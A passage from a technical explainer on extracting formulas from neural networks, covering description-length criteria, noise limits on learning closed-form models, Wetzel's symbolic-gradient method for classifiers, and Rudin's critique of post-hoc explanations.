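The likelihood measures the fit, k is the number of nodes and n is the number of different symbols in the formula. Each constant θ is rounded to a multiple of Δ, and the log 2 term encodes its sign. The survey *Are you sure?* (2026) explains that a larger Δ means fewer digits for the constant but can worsen the fit. The best choice is Δ = √(12/I), where I measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the constant moves away from its best value. Therefore, if the fit is sensitive to a constant, that constant needs more digits, which makes the description longer.

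By this measure, the one-parameter formula doesn't compress the data. Its 11 symbols take about 33 bits, but α takes 8,000, so the total is slightly more than the 8,000 bits needed to list the data. A straight line has five symbols, including two constants of about 11 bits each, and takes about 32 bits. If the line narrows each value to a sixteenth of its original range, each point's error takes four bits instead of the eight needed for the value itself, and the total is about 4,030 bits.

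*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) argues that description length should replace three arbitrary choices in ordinary symbolic regression: the measure of error, the measure of complexity and the rule for picking a formula from the Pareto front. But a formula's length still depends on the choice of available symbols and how likely each one is. In Desmond's search for the energy field that may have driven the early expansion of the universe, the formula with the shortest description was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). When the method gave shorter codes to patterns common in published theories, it selected formulas such as θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) instead.

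Another problem with using description length on a network is that the network can label as many inputs as the user wants. With ten times as many points, any improvement in fit saves ten times as many bits, while the formula's symbols take the same number of bits as before. With enough points, almost any added term that reduces the error shortens the total description. The user therefore has to decide how much error to tolerate and how many points to count, because description length doesn't determine either.

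### When noise hides the true formula

Even a perfect search can't always identify the formula that generated a dataset. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022), Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues generated data from known formulas, added random noise and looked for the formula with the shortest description. They counted the true formula as unlearnable from a dataset if another formula had a shorter description.

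In one test, a formula with two inputs was used to generate 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. At low noise, the true formula always had the shortest description. When the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.6, a different formula had the shortest description for some datasets. Above 2, this happened for virtually all of them. At still higher noise, the formula with the shortest description was usually trivial, such as a constant.

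They estimated the limit by asking when a constant becomes a shorter description than the true formula. For large datasets, this happens at a noise level of about

√(VN / (2D + (k − 1) ln N))

where V is the variance of the true formula's values, N is the number of points, D is how many more nats the true formula takes than a constant, and k is its number of constants. If V = 1, D = 20 and k = 3, the limit is about 4.3 for 1,000 points and 40 for 100,000. More data can therefore overcome any fixed amount of noise. The estimate is an upper bound, because a formula of intermediate length may beat the true one at lower noise.

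This result applies only to methods that rely on the data alone. A physicist with independent reasons to expect a certain formula could still choose it correctly. Above the limit, a wrong formula can predict almost as well as the true one, since noise causes most of the error in either case.

The limit doesn't apply directly to equation extraction, because a network's outputs contain no random noise and the user can request more of them. But if the network was trained on noisy data, its errors are part of its function. By collecting more outputs, the user can measure those errors more precisely but can't average them away, so a search can recover the network's function perfectly and still miss the law behind the data.

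A network can also add errors when the data are nearly exact. In the same experiments, small neural networks stopped improving once the noise fell below a certain level, because they couldn't interpolate perfectly between the points, while the formula with the shortest description kept improving. With only two inputs and a short true formula, searching for the formula directly in the data worked better than extracting it from a network.

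### Classifiers that use a formula but don't output it

A network that sorts inputs into two classes can base its decision on a simple formula even if no simple formula matches its output. Suppose the correct class depends on whether g = x₁² + 2x₂² is greater than 1. Training rewards the network for giving a probability near 1 on one side of this boundary and near 0 on the other, but it doesn't determine how quickly the probability changes in between. At g = 1.5, one network might give 62% and another 99%, and both would classify the input correctly.

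Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes such a network as

F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

The sigmoid is a fixed S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, whereas the network learns φ, which may be too irregular for any short formula. A search for a formula that matches F has to reproduce φ as well as g, so it may fail even though g is simple.

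Wetzel's remedy is to match directions instead of values. If f = φ(g), then the chain rule gives

∇f = φ′(g) ∇g

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which f rises fastest. If f = φ(g), then ∇f = φ′(g)∇g. Since φ′(g) is a single number at each input, it can rescale or reverse ∇g but can't otherwise change its direction. Dividing each gradient by its length therefore removes the effect of φ, except possibly its sign. The method removes the final sigmoid, discards inputs where the network's prediction is almost certain, and computes the gradients at the remaining inputs. PySR then searches for a formula whose normalised gradients point the same way.

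Wetzel tested this method on six boundaries with two to six inputs and reports recovering the exact form of four and a good approximation of the other two. Ordinary symbolic classification, which fits a formula directly to the class labels, recovered three. For x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂², the method returned a weighted sum of the two inputs, which Wetzel squared and rescaled to get x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂². Squaring is legitimate because the method is not designed to recover the outer function.

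In the hardest case, the true rule was A/B > 1, where A and B are expressions in the inputs and B is positive. The search returned A − B. Since A/B > 1 exactly when A − B > 0, both formulas give the same boundary, and the labels could not have trained the network to use one rather than the other. Wetzel instead regards the result as a failure to learn division, and suggests that the search found an approximation to it.

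Another experiment shows that an equation can match a classifier's decisions without representing what the network computes. The data contained only points where x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 or both below 1, so either product was enough to classify them. Symbolic classification used only x₁x₂. Wetzel's method found that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and a plot of the network's output against this sum confirmed it. The two rules agree on the data but can disagree when one product is high and the other low, so testing inputs that break the usual correlations would reveal the difference.

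The method loses the threshold, such as the 1 in g > 1, because adding a constant to a formula doesn't change its gradient. The user can recover the threshold by plotting the classes against g. The method also doesn't work with a single input, where every normalised gradient is 1 or −1. It needs smooth networks, because the kinks in ReLU networks disturb the gradients. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) applies the same idea to the quantities inside a network.

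### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation simpler than its network must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the network everywhere, nobody would need the network. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, a person facing a decision about bail or medical treatment can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%. Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, and says that such models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful columns in a table.

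An explanation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

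A formula that is wrong for some inputs can still be useful. Tan and colleagues point out that F = ma is a deliberately inexact description of real motion, since it leaves out relativistic effects. Physicists can rely on it because they know when those effects matter. Similarly, a clockmaker who needs 1% accuracy can safely use 1 + θ²/16 if they know that the pendulum never swings beyond 73°.

An equation that is slightly wrong almost everywhere can still be used to work out some of the network's decisions if its maximum error is known. Suppose a bank's network approves loans with a score above 0.5, and someone has proved that an equation is always within 0.05 of the network's score for a certain range of applicants. If the equation gives an applicant in that range 0.62, the network's score must be at least 0.57, so it approves the loan. If the equation gives 0.52, the network's score could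 be on either side of 0.5, so the bank has to run the network.

This answers the 90% objection only if the error limit holds for every applicant in the range. An average error doesn't establish that, and proofs are rarely available for large networks. A limit on output error also doesn't show which inputs the network uses, so it wouldn't have settled the dispute about COMPAS. Testing which inputs matter would require changing one input while holding the others fixed, then comparing how the network's and the equation's outputs change.
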